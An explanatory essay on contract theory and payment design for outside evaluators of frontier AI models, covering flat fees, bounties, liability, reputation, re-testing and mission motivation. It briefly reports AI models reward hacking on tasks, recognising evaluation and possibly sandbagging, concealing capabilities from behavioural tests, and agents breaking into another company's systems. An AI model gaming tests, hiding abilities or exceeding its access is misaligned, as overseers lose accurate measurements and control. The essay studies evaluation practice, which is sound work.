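# Fixed fees and mission motivation for AI evaluators whose effort and results cannot be checked

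## Why a client cannot tell a careful AI evaluation from a careless one

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Because a developer benefits from a reassuring result, outside organisations and individuals also evaluate its models or review its safety claims. These outside evaluators include nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio, companies such as Irregular and Accenture, and government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The client is whoever commissions and pays for the evaluation, often the developer, though it can also be a regulator, a fund or a donor. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,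 2026), a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers generally funds the work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of frontier developers, divides the work that clients buy into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In a confirmation job, the evaluator re-runs the developer's own tests or checks whether the developer's conclusions follow from them. In a robustness job, the evaluator chooses the method and looks for dangers or weak safeguards that the developer's tests may have missed. In a supplementation job, the evaluator provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity. In every case the client pays for a judgement about a model, and the value of that judgement depends on how hard the evaluator looked.

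### What an evaluator's effort consists of

Effort is the care, time, skill and computing power that an evaluator puts into finding what a model can do. The main case is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability before scoring it. A model rarely shows everything it can do at the first request, because it may refuse, lose track of a long task, or lack a tool that any serious user would give it. The evaluator therefore rewrites the prompts, supplies tools, sometimes trains the model further, and builds a harness, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps.

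Choices at this stage can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test in which models attacked simulated computer networks. When the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget they tried. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would still have produced a respectable-looking score. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, because the score then does not measure the ability in question. OpenAI has an interest here, since it wants evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through its own product, Codex. But METR, UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research have all diagnosed the same problem, according to *Frontier Lag*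 (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models. The audit argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method describes only a testing configuration.

Evaluators also spend effort checking whether a success was real. METR's first analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring, and without those cases the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but when Apollo read the records of its reasoning, it found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison samples.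 An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed this and written a shorter, more reassuring report.

### Why neither the work nor the result settles the matter

The client does not see most of this effort, because specialists do the work, often on their own machines. The quality of an evaluation also depends largely on what the specialists thought of trying. The client can count hours and tokens, but an evaluator can spend both on a bad prompt. Economists use the term credence good for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it, such as a car repair. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models, since buyers rely on test scores because they cannot assess a model's abilities directly, and regulators also have to act on public signals. An evaluation is also a credence good, because the client who relies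 on its score has no similar score for judging the evaluator.

The result does not reveal how much effort went into the test, since a low score may come from a weak model or a weak test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that a test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers have to elicit its capabilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that tests of behaviour give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a model that conceals an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. In the paper's framework, harder elicitation of such a model does not help, though a more discerning evaluator can. Even a careful evaluator can therefore miss a danger, so a miss does not prove negligence to the client.

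Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how little a client learns. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, which a careful evaluator finds 90% of the time and a careless one finds 30% of the time. The developer fixes whatever the evaluator finds, and one in a hundred missed abilities leads to a disaster within the year.

| What the client observes | Probability with a careful evaluator | Probability with a careless evaluator |
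|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reports a danger | 9% | 3% |
| The evaluator reports no danger | 91% | 97% |
| A disaster follows within the year | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| No disaster follows within the year | 99.99% | 99.93% |

A client who thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the probability of carelessness from 50% to about 52% after receiving a clean report. A year without a disaster, taken alone, lowers it only from 50% to 49.985%. The client would need more than a thousand such years, each after a fresh evaluation, before the odds reached two to one in favour of the evaluator being careful. A quiet year is weak evidence because disasters are rare and developers' filters and monitors can stop a danger that the evaluator overlooked. The Frontier Model Forum's report lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety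 reasoning, and clients make this mistake when they take a quiet year as proof of good testing.

Even when something goes wrong, the evaluator may have had no chance to catch it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, an AI evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version of a model, until recently the usual kind, could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

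A client may wait indefinitely for evidence that an AI evaluation was careless. Careless bridge inspections are easier to detect, because traffic loads the bridge every day, a crack widens whether or not anyone has noted it, and the next inspector will probably see it. Over the years, an inspector who skips the difficult parts builds up a record of errors. Evidence of poor oversight has also emerged in aviation, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. As Brundage and colleagues recount, the crashes exposed a certification system in which Boeing had approved 96% of the parts itself. Internal surveys showed that 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the regulator perceived undue pressure from management. The evidence came too late for the passengers, but it could be traced back to the certification.

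### The client's problem in economic terms

Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to do less than agreed when the other side cannot see what one did. Clients usually respond by tying pay to something that varies with effort, as when an employer pays a fruit picker by the basket. This requires an informative signal, which is anything observable whose probabilities change with the evaluator's effort. If there is none, contract theory implies that pay should be a flat fee, the same whatever the evaluator does or reports. A flat fee gives the evaluator no financial reason to do more than the minimum, so any further diligence has to come from intrinsic motivation, the willingness to work hard for the sake of the work or its purpose.

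The client therefore has to find out whether it can tie a reward to anything in the engagement. If it cannot, it has to find an evaluator who will work carefully when nobody can watch or grade the work, and keep that evaluator careful.

Real engagements vary in how close they come to the limiting case, in which the client has no signals at all. In the invented example, a careful evaluator is three times as likely to report a danger, and others can often reproduce a reported danger. Penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own computer systems, has the same asymmetry, since a tester who breaks in easily has shown that the defences are weak, while one who fails has shown much less. Some errors also surface after release, and a client can compare these discoveries with what the evaluator reported. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the most dangerous attacks on a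 model's safeguards may come to light only then, when many different people start probing the model.

Documentation also helps a client judge an evaluation. OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports state the claim under test, the exact system, the harness, the number of attempts, the cost, the token budget, and the checks for reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. From such a report, a client can see whether an evaluator stopped while scores were still rising. A client can also pay someone else to re-run the tests, which according to the Frontier Model Forum often reveals errors in how the first team carried them out. These measures reveal the quantity of work better than its quality. If the evaluator never thought of a prompt, the logs will not contain it, and a second team that repeats the procedure will omit it too.

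### How much of the work real engagements leave on record

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing as of the end of 2025. They found that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model and often had only days, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months. Evaluators also had a fraction of the computing power, staff and specialised tools of the developers' own teams. Most could only send queries to the model and read its answers. Some faced further obstacles, such as severe limits on the number of queries and providers who changed the model halfway through the evaluation.

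Developers and evaluators negotiated a new confidential contract for almost every evaluation. Regulators and the public seldom learned what the evaluator had agreed to test or was allowed to publish. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model, often mentioned outside testers only in general terms, and Google DeepMind typically did not name them. Evaluators also differed in their scoring, their procedures and what they considered dangerous.

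Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and they drew on their own experience where published sources were lacking. Evaluators have reason to ask for more time and access, so a client may want to discount their account somewhat. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports that outside evaluators get days rather than weeks, and notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues expect that wider access and longer periods would reduce false negatives, in which the evaluator fails to detect a dangerous ability that the model has.

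Short deadlines, the lack of a common method and confidentiality make poor evaluations more likely and carelessness harder to recognise. If the evaluator had only four days, the client cannot tell whether a thin report reflects the lack of time or a lack of interest. When evaluators share no common method, the client has no normal result to compare the report with. Confidentiality keeps the details from other evaluators, who would be most likely to notice a shoddy test.

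Access has improved for a few evaluators since Brundage and colleagues wrote. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

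OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first evaluators working inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Six weeks is long by the standards of 2025, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but came to a similar view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the oversight is voluntary and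 that Anthropic admits standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled.

These arrangements partly relieve the shortage of time and information, but they probably do less to make effort visible. A developer with evaluators in its offices can see when they come in and which files they open, but not whether they have pursued the most worrying explanation of what they found. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's four agreements as covering alignment, monitoring and safeguards, so they do not by themselves change the conditions under which evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. A regulator or donor who commissions such a test sees less than the developer does, and has to rely on the evaluator's report and whatever the contract allows the evaluator to disclose about the method.

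## Deciding whether pay can depend on anything, and setting the fee

A client that wants to reward diligence can list everything it will be able to observe, from the report itself to events after the model's release, and check whether each item is an informative signal of effort. Part of the pay can in principle depend on any item that is. Whether the reward could be large enough to change the evaluator's behaviour is a separate question that requires numbers to answer.

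### An example to calculate with

Let effort be a number *e* between 0 and 1, the chance that the evaluator finds a dangerous capability if the model has one. Effort costs the evaluator $500,000 × *e*² in staff time and computing power, so an effort of 0.2 costs $20,000, 0.5 costs $125,000, and 0.8 costs $320,000. The cost rises faster than the chance of success because an evaluator tries the cheapest methods first, such as running a standard set of prompts before building a custom harness.

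No client would accept an empty report, so the evaluator needs an *e* of at least 0.2 to produce something presentable. The evaluator could earn $100,000 from other work in the same period. As in the earlier example, one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and one in a hundred missed abilities leads to a disaster within the year. All these figures are invented. For now the evaluator cares only about money.

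### What the client can observe

Pay cannot sensibly depend on report length. An evaluator can write sixty pages about a weak test, while a careful evaluator may need only ten.

Hours and tokens are more promising, since nobody does a thorough evaluation in an afternoon. But they track effort less closely as soon as pay depends on them. An evaluator that charges by the hour can run a routine benchmark overnight and bill for all those hours. The items that OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report are harder to pad, and a client can use them when specifying the job.

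The verdict and later events do change with effort, as the following probabilities for the example show. The last row assumes that the client always hires a second evaluator, whose effort is 0.8.

| What the client observes | Probability at effort 0.2 | Probability at effort 0.8 | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reports a real danger | 2% | 8% | Whether the model has one |
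| The evaluator reports no danger | 98% | 92% | The evaluator's willingness to report bad news |
| A disaster follows within the year | 0.08% | 0.02% | The developer's other safeguards |
| A second evaluator finds a danger that the first missed | 6.4% | 1.6% | The second evaluator's own diligence |

Each of these signals is at least slightly informative, but the revealing events are rare, and the evaluator writes one of the signals itself.

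### Why pay should be flat when nothing is informative

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) when pay should depend on a signal. The limiting case, in which no signal responds to effort, takes only a few steps to derive.

Write *x* for whatever the client observes, *p*(*x* | *e*) for its probability when effort is *e*, *w*(*x*) for the payment, *c*(*e*) for the cost of effort, and *u* for the value that the evaluator puts on money. The evaluator chooses *e* to make its expected value as large as possible:

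Σ *p*(*x* | *e*) · *u*(*w*(*x*) − *c*(*e*))

Now suppose that the probabilities do not depend on effort, so that *p*(*x* | *e*) = *p*(*x*). Effort is then only a cost, and working less raises the evaluator's income whatever *x* is. The evaluator therefore chooses the minimum effort, 0.2, under every payment scheme.

Since no payment scheme changes the evaluator's effort, the client only needs to find the cheapest one the evaluator will accept. For a risk-averse evaluator, to whom an extra dollar matters less the more it already has, that is a flat fee. Such an evaluator would prefer a fixed fee slightly below *W* to a varying payment that averages *W*, so the client can replace any varying payment with a flat fee and spend less. A risk-neutral evaluator cares only about the average, so a flat fee of *W* is just as good as a varying payment that averages *W*, but no better.

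In the example, this mistake costs the client an extra $100,000 on average. Suppose the client makes most of the fee depend on a coin toss, which is a fair model of a signal unrelated to effort, and the evaluator values its net income by its square root, a standard textbook form of risk aversion. A flat fee of $120,000 leaves the evaluator $100,000 after costs, and it accepts. A coin toss between $20,000 and $220,000 has the same average fee, but the evaluator nets either nothing or $200,000 and values that gamble at only $50,000. To make the gamble acceptable, the client has to raise the upper prize to $420,000. This raises the average fee to $220,000, while effort stays at 0.2.

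Holmström's general formula covers signals that do respond to effort. In his version the cost of effort enters separately from the value of money, and the best payment satisfies

1 / *u*′(*w*(*x*)) = λ + μ · *p*ₑ(*x* | *e*) / *p*(*x* | *e*)

Here *u*′ is the value of one more dollar, *p*ₑ is the rate at which the probability of *x* changes with effort, λ reflects the need to get the evaluator to accept the contract, and μ reflects the need to get it to put in effort. If the last ratio is zero for every *x*, the right-hand side is constant and so is the pay. Otherwise pay should be higher after events that hard work makes proportionately more likely. The formula also implies that pay should depend on an additional signal only if it gives information about effort that the other signals don't, so a client who has the logs has no reason to base pay on report length as well.

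At an effort of 0.8, the ratio is 1.25 for finding a real danger, −0.11 for a clean report, −5 for a disaster and about 0.001 for a year without a disaster. So under the formula, nearly all the reward and punishment falls on the rare events, and a year without a disaster should earn the evaluator almost nothing extra.

### What the fee buys

The fee has to satisfy the participation constraint, meaning that it must leave the evaluator at least as well off as its other work would. An evaluator that plans to work at 0.2 needs $100,000 to match its other work and $20,000 to cover its costs, so the lowest fee it will accept is $120,000.

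Suppose the client offers $300,000 in the hope of better work. The evaluator keeps $280,000 at an effort of 0.2 and would lose $20,000 at 0.8. Extra effort costs it as much as before and still earns it nothing, so it stays at 0.2. The additional $180,000 makes the evaluator better off but buys the client no more testing. If the client could see effort and enforce a promise of 0.8, it would pay $420,000 and get that level of effort. Otherwise, a clause promising 0.8 cannot be enforced, because nobody can tell when the evaluator has broken it. A motivated evaluator may choose to do more than the minimum, and then the fee has to cover that work too.

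The client can partly control what counts as presentable by refusing to pay until the report documents a baseline run through a capable harness, a token budget raised until scores level off, and a human review of the successes. If these requirements raise the floor from 0.2 to 0.4, the evaluator's costs rise to $80,000 and the lowest acceptable fee to $180,000. This is probably the best use of observable inputs, since a fee $60,000 higher doubles the chance of catching a danger. But it only works for things the client can specify and check, and the most valuable ideas in an evaluation tend not to be among them.

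The form of payment also matters. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both, and some decline because of their organisational philosophy. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access and tokens. In the terms of the example, METR works for a flat fee of zero, so its donors have to satisfy the participation constraint instead.

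Free tokens lower the cost of each additional test, but a purely self-interested evaluator would keep the saving and still do only the minimum. They are also less secure than cash. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies the resources behind African evaluation projects and counts philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

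### Why a fee tied to the verdict buys a verdict

Holmström's formula applies to what the evaluator found, but the client sees only what the evaluator wrote. So the formula does not by itself justify basing pay on the verdict, even though the verdict shifts with effort.

Suppose that a developer adds a $50,000 bonus for a clean report. An honest evaluator expects to collect $49,000 of it on average at an effort of 0.2, but only $46,000 at 0.8, so the bonus slightly discourages effort. A dishonest evaluator can collect the full bonus by leaving out any danger it finds. A bonus for reporting danger, with no further condition, would instead encourage evaluators to report danger whether or not they found any.

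The developers and evaluators who have published their terms rule out pay that depends on results, or at least treat it as a problem. OpenAI stated in November 2025 that "no payment is ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment." This commitment is valuable but narrow. It still allows payment by the hour or by the deliverable. It also does not cover whom OpenAI hires for the next model, so an evaluator that hopes for another contract may suspect that its last verdict counts. Outsiders would have trouble checking the terms of a particular job, because the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the statement define the agreement's terms as confidential.

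Evaluators have addressed contingent pay in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent organisations working in the public interest, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists METR staff among the standard's contributors. According to Dave and colleagues, the standard covers contingent compensation alongside model access and recusal, which makes pay one of the conditions of independence. Adan and colleagues take from it the conditions evaluators need for their work, which are at minimum open-ended queries to the model, enough computing power for exploratory testing, enough time, and control over the methods and the presentation of results.

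Conditions like these make high effort possible, and a ban on pay that depends on results keeps the client's wishes from influencing the report, but neither gives the evaluator in the example a reason to raise effort above 0.2.

Paying an evaluator for finding a danger can work if someone else reproduces the danger before the client pays, as happens when software companies pay for reported security flaws. In the example, a bounty of *R* dollars is worth 0.1 × *e* × *R* to the evaluator on average. The evaluator works up to the point where the gain from a little more effort equals its cost, which gives *e* = *R* / $10 million. The evaluator already works at 0.2, so a bounty below $2 million changes nothing. To raise effort to 0.8, the client must offer $8 million for a confirmed danger, and it pays $640,000 on average for work that costs the evaluator $320,000.

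Even then the evaluator earns nothing in 92% of cases, which a small organisation could hardly survive without reserves. The scheme also depends on the client wanting bad news. A regulator or donor might offer such a bounty, but a developer would be paying for a reason to delay its own product. And the evaluator would focus on dangers that are easy to demonstrate and neglect those that take judgement to recognise.

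### Liability and the threat of losing the client

A liability rule resembles a bounty in reverse, since the evaluator pays when a missed danger leads to harm. It can apply only after a disaster that investigators can trace to the miss. A disaster within the year is so unlikely that the penalty has to be enormous. The same calculation as for the bounty gives *e* = penalty / $1 billion, so the evaluator ignores any penalty below $200 million and works at 0.8 only if it stands to lose $800 million.

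An evaluator with $10 million in assets can lose at most $10 million, whatever a court awards. Insurance would raise that limit, but the insurer would then need to know how carefully the evaluator works, which it can observe no better than the client can. A negligence rule, which punishes only careless evaluators, requires the court to reconstruct the evaluator's effort from the records.

Another way to punish carelessness is to stop hiring the evaluator. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) is the standard account of what economists call efficiency wages. A firm pays its workers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismisses anyone it catches shirking. Workers then have something to lose, so a higher flat fee produces more effort, provided the firm observes shirking at least some of the time. The claim that a fee buys only acceptance applies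 where the firm never observes it.

Suppose that the client commissions one evaluation a year, that the evaluator values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and that a dismissed evaluator falls back on its $100,000 alternative. Let *q* be the chance that the client notices when the evaluator puts in effort of 0.2 after agreeing to 0.8. Skimping saves the evaluator $300,000 this year but risks all its future surplus. The smallest fee that makes honest work worthwhile is about $420,000 plus $33,000 divided by *q*. If the client detects skimping half the time, it must pay about $487,000 per evaluation. If it detects one case in twenty, the fee rises to about $1.09 million. The required fee grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, and no fee is enough if the client never notices. A client whose only evidence is whether a disaster occurs within the year would have to pay roughly $56 million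 per evaluation, and would still occasionally dismiss a careful but unlucky evaluator.

Generous terms also give an evaluator a reason to please the client. If the client is the developer, the evaluator may expect an unwelcome report to end the relationship sooner than a careless one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, to reduce familiarity bias and the risk that the developer captures them over repeated engagements. But rotation removes the future business that makes an efficiency wage work, so a client has to decide whether it worries more about capture or careless work. Rotation seems the better choice when the client is a developer, because a developer wants a reassuring result. A regulator that can check some of the work has more reason to keep a good evaluator for years.

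### Reputation

Reputation can motivate effort without a contract that ties pay to results. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) considers a manager on a fixed salary whose output depends on talent, effort and luck. Future employers see the output but cannot separate the three, so the manager works hard to look talented and earn more later. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, but a manager who slackened would look less talented than he is. The incentive is strongest at the start of a career and fades as the market learns how talented the manager is.

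The mechanism works only if people who might hire the evaluator can see output that depends on effort. AI evaluators partly meet this condition. OpenAI lists work that outsiders have published after its review, including METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5, and other specialists can judge the methods in such reports. When METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half after human review, readers could see that someone had checked the results. A new evaluator trying to build a reputation would have good reason to do such checks, though by Holmström's reasoning an established one would have less.

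Reputation is a weaker incentive where the client controls publication. OpenAI's contract excerpts require evaluators to submit publications for its written approval, and they count what evaluators discover with an unreleased model as confidential. The company says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy. Even if it never refuses permission on other grounds, an evaluator cannot be sure in advance that good work will be published. Reputation is a stronger incentive under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which allows METR to publish without prior approval.

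Reputation from published work also rewards ingenuity more reliably than thoroughness, because people notice a striking discovery but usually don't notice a danger that the evaluator missed. The effect of reputation also depends on who decides which evaluators get work. An evaluator gains by being hard to satisfy if regulators and other researchers decide, but may gain by being easy to work with if developers do.

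### Scoring forecasts, and scoring evaluators against each other

A client can also ask the evaluator for a probability instead of a verdict and pay according to how well the probability fits the truth. Under a proper scoring rule, which weather services use to judge forecasters, people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Under the quadratic rule, for example, the forecaster loses a stake multiplied by the squared error, so someone who gives a 10% chance of danger loses 1% of the stake if there is no danger and 81% if there is.

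The rule also rewards testing, since better tests give sharper forecasts. After finding nothing, an honest evaluator at an effort of 0.2 should put the chance of a hidden danger at 8.2%, and one at 0.8 should put it at 2.2%. To make 0.8 worth the expense, the stake must be about $8.4 million, even if the truth about every model eventually becomes known. If it became known for only one randomly chosen model in a hundred, the stake would have to be about $840 million. In practice the sample isn't random either, since using a model may reveal a dangerous ability but can never show that it has none.

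In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method that compares one person's report with another's when neither can be checked against the truth. To use it for AI evaluation, a client would hire two evaluators to test the same model separately. The client would use the first one's report to calculate how likely the second is to report a danger, then pay the first by a proper scoring rule according to what the second reports. If the second evaluator is honest, the first does best by being honest too, because a false report would produce a worse prediction. Scaling up these payments enough can also make effort worthwhile. The method requires a second evaluator whose findings are linked to the first one's through the truth about the model.

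Paying the two evaluators just for agreeing would not reward careful work. In the example, two evaluators who both work at 0.2 agree 96.8% of the time, nearly always because both find nothing, and two who both work at 0.8 agree just as often. But the careful pair makes joint discoveries in 6.4% of models, compared with 0.4% for the careless pair, so a workable scheme has to base pay mainly on joint discoveries.

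Suppose the client pays each evaluator $10 million when both find the same danger. An evaluator who expects its counterpart to put in an effort of 0.8 does best by matching it, and the same is true at 0.2. The payment can therefore support either a careful pair or a careless one, and the scheme doesn't determine which the client gets. Peer prediction proper has a similar weakness. If the second evaluator will write a clean report regardless, the first can predict it perfectly without running any tests. The evaluators could also agree to report the same invented danger, and the client would then need someone to reproduce it, as it would with a bounty.

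Such a scheme is an awkward fit for frontier AI testing. Evaluators are few and know one another, so they can easily reach a shared understanding of what to report, whether or not it is honest. They may also use the same public tools and miss the same problems, which the scheme would score as reliable agreement.

### How effort rises once someone can verify

All these devices get stronger when somebody re-examines the model. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) analyses this for financial auditing, where nobody can observe the auditor's effort directly either. In the paper's setup, effort makes the auditor less likely to give a clean opinion on a bad report. A stakeholder, representing investors, then checks clean opinions and discovers the true state of the firm with probability *a*. An auditor whose error is discovered suffers a loss *L*. The auditor's best effort is proportional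 to *a* times *L*, so without verification the auditor makes no effort. The stakeholder never needs to see the effort itself, because checking the state of the firm is enough.

With the numbers of the running example, the formula becomes *e* = *a* × *L* / $10 million. Suppose the evaluator's business with the client is worth $4 million and exposure would end it. If a missed danger were certain to be exposed, the evaluator would choose an effort of 0.4. If the chance of exposure were one in two, the formula gives 0.2, which is the effort the evaluator would choose even without the threat. Exposure can't be certain, because a re-test can also miss dangers. A second team that finds four dangers in five can expose at most 80% of the first team's misses.

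Gao and colleagues also ask when the checker should decide how much to check. A checker who waits for the report has little reason to examine a clean one, because most clean reports are right. The auditor foresees this and works less. Waiting also leads the client to check good evaluators less. After a clean report, the chance of hidden danger is 2.2% if the client expects an effort of 0.8 from its evaluator, and 8.2% if it expects 0.2, so it would check the more trusted evaluator about a quarter as intensively. The client can avoid the problem by committing, before the work begins, to have a fixed share of clean reports re-tested, and by announcing this so that the evaluator can take it into account.

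The alternative is to have a knowledgeable reviewer decide case by case, as accountants do when they review one another's audits. The paper's main result is that this is better for the stakeholder only if the reviewer's private information is good enough. Otherwise pre-committed inspection is better, and higher checking costs favour it further. An expert reading an AI evaluation does have some private information. For example, they might recognise that a report should be re-tested because scores were still climbing at the highest token budget. But re-testing a frontier model is expensive, and the most important omissions may leave no sign in the report, so in most engagements a fixed schedule of re-tests looks safer than relying on a reviewer's suspicions.

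The model leaves out two problems that matter here. In the model, the auditor always reports its findings honestly and is never tempted to soften a result. Peer reviewers also have no reason to be lenient with colleagues who will later review them. Gao and colleagues leave this second problem for future work, but a small field like AI evaluation can hardly avoid it.

Verification also raises the fee. An evaluator that chooses an effort of 0.4 when exposure is certain still misses a danger in 6% of evaluations. Each miss costs it $4 million, which averages $240,000 per evaluation. It also has $80,000 of costs and could earn $100,000 elsewhere, so it would refuse the job for less than $420,000. A client able to enforce a promise could have bought an effort of 0.8 for the same amount.

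## Working out how much effort motivation will supply without pay

Suppose the evaluator in the example cares about finding dangers as well as about money. It then loses something by skimping on effort, whether or not the client notices. How much effort it will put in for this reason depends on how strongly it cares and what exactly it cares about.

### How a bonus and a mission substitute for each other

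*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) sets out the standard model. A principal, the client here, hires an agent for a project that either succeeds or fails. Harder work makes success more likely. The principal cannot see the work but can verify whether the project succeeded, so it can pay a fixed wage plus a bonus for success. The agent has no savings to put up as a bond, so its pay can never fall below some minimum. Neither side minds risk, and each knows what the other cares about.

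What sets the model apart is that some agents value success for its own sake, as a doctor may want to save lives or a researcher to advance knowledge. This value, θ, is large if the agent and the principal share a mission, smaller if their missions differ, and zero if either of them is interested only in money. With the cost parameter *c* that Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, uses in a lecture on the model, an agent who gets a wage *w* and a bonus *b* chooses effort to maximise

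*e* · (*b* + θ) + *w* − (*c*/2) · *e*²

A little more effort brings the agent *b* + θ and costs it *c* · *e*, so it works until the two are equal:

*e* = (*b* + θ) / *c*

In the running example, the evaluator's cost is $500,000 × *e*², which is half of $1 million × *e*², so *c* is $1 million. Suppose the evaluator values full detection, the certainty of finding any danger that is there, at $600,000. Since one model in ten is dangerous, this means it values each danger it finds at $6 million.

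Motivation can then replace part of the bounty. To get an effort of 0.8, a client that could confirm dangers would have to offer this evaluator a bounty of $2 million, compared with $8 million for a purely self-interested one. An evaluator that detected every danger would earn $200,000 on average from the smaller bounty. At an effort of 0.8, the client's average payment falls from $640,000 to $160,000.

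Besley and Ghatak also derive the bonus that is best for the principal. If the agent has poor alternatives, this bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the principal and to the agent. A client that values full detection at $1 million should therefore offer this evaluator $200,000, the same as the bounty just described. An agent that values success at least as much as the principal does should get no bonus.

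In the model, the best bonus raises the client's expected gain by (π − θ)² / 4*c*, where π is the client's own valuation. A client that cannot pay a bonus loses this amount, which in the example is $40,000 on top of $600,000. The loss grows with the square of the gap between π and θ, so a client that has to pay a flat fee should want an evaluator that cares nearly as much as it does.

Among organisations that work for a mission, those that pay the largest bonuses tend to get the least effort. Each agent would still work harder for a larger bonus, but principals offer large bonuses mainly to agents who don't share their mission. A tester who asks for performance pay may therefore not share the client's mission.

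### What matching the mission is worth

Sharing a mission means valuing the particular result the regulator wants, not just approving of safety in general. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and can choose between two equally skilled evaluators. One exists to prevent pandemics and values full detection at $600,000. The other cares mostly about deceptive behaviour in AI systems and values the biological finding at $300,000. On a flat fee, the first supplies effort of 0.6 and the second 0.3, although the two might score about the same on a questionnaire about commitment to AI safety.

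A client can also adjust the mission. Besley and Ghatak consider a principal and an agent who prefer somewhat different missions and can write the choice into the contract. When the principal can also pay a bonus and cares more about success than the agent does, the best compromise is halfway between their preferences. Without a bonus, the same equations put the best compromise closer to the agent's preference, because the agent's enthusiasm is then the only source of effort. The regulator could, for example, let the second evaluator spend part of the engagement investigating whether the model hides its biological knowledge, a question both find worthwhile.

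Changing the mission later can reduce effort. Besley and Ghatak note that when elections replace the principal of a public agency, the agency's productivity can fall until staff who share the new aims join. An evaluator that a government hired to look for weapons risks may work less hard if the next government wants it to look for political bias.

### Setting the bonus to zero

In Besley and Ghatak's model, the principal can verify success but may choose not to reward it. The client of an AI evaluation has less choice because nobody can confirm that a clean verdict was right. With *b* = 0, the formula becomes *e* = θ / *c*, and the evaluator that values full detection at $600,000 chooses an effort of 0.6, which costs it $180,000.

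The flat fee now gets the client three times the detection of an evaluator working at the 0.2 minimum. But an evaluator that values full detection at less than $200,000 still does only what it needs for a presentable report, just as it would if offered a small bounty.

The fee, perhaps with help from donors, has to cover the $180,000 in cash for salaries and computing, however motivated the evaluator is. Raising the fee above that does not increase effort, whether the evaluator is motivated or selfish. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a principal whose agent has good alternatives pays more through the bonus, which raises effort. A client limited to a flat fee also has to match those alternatives, but the extra pay only gets the evaluator to accept the job.

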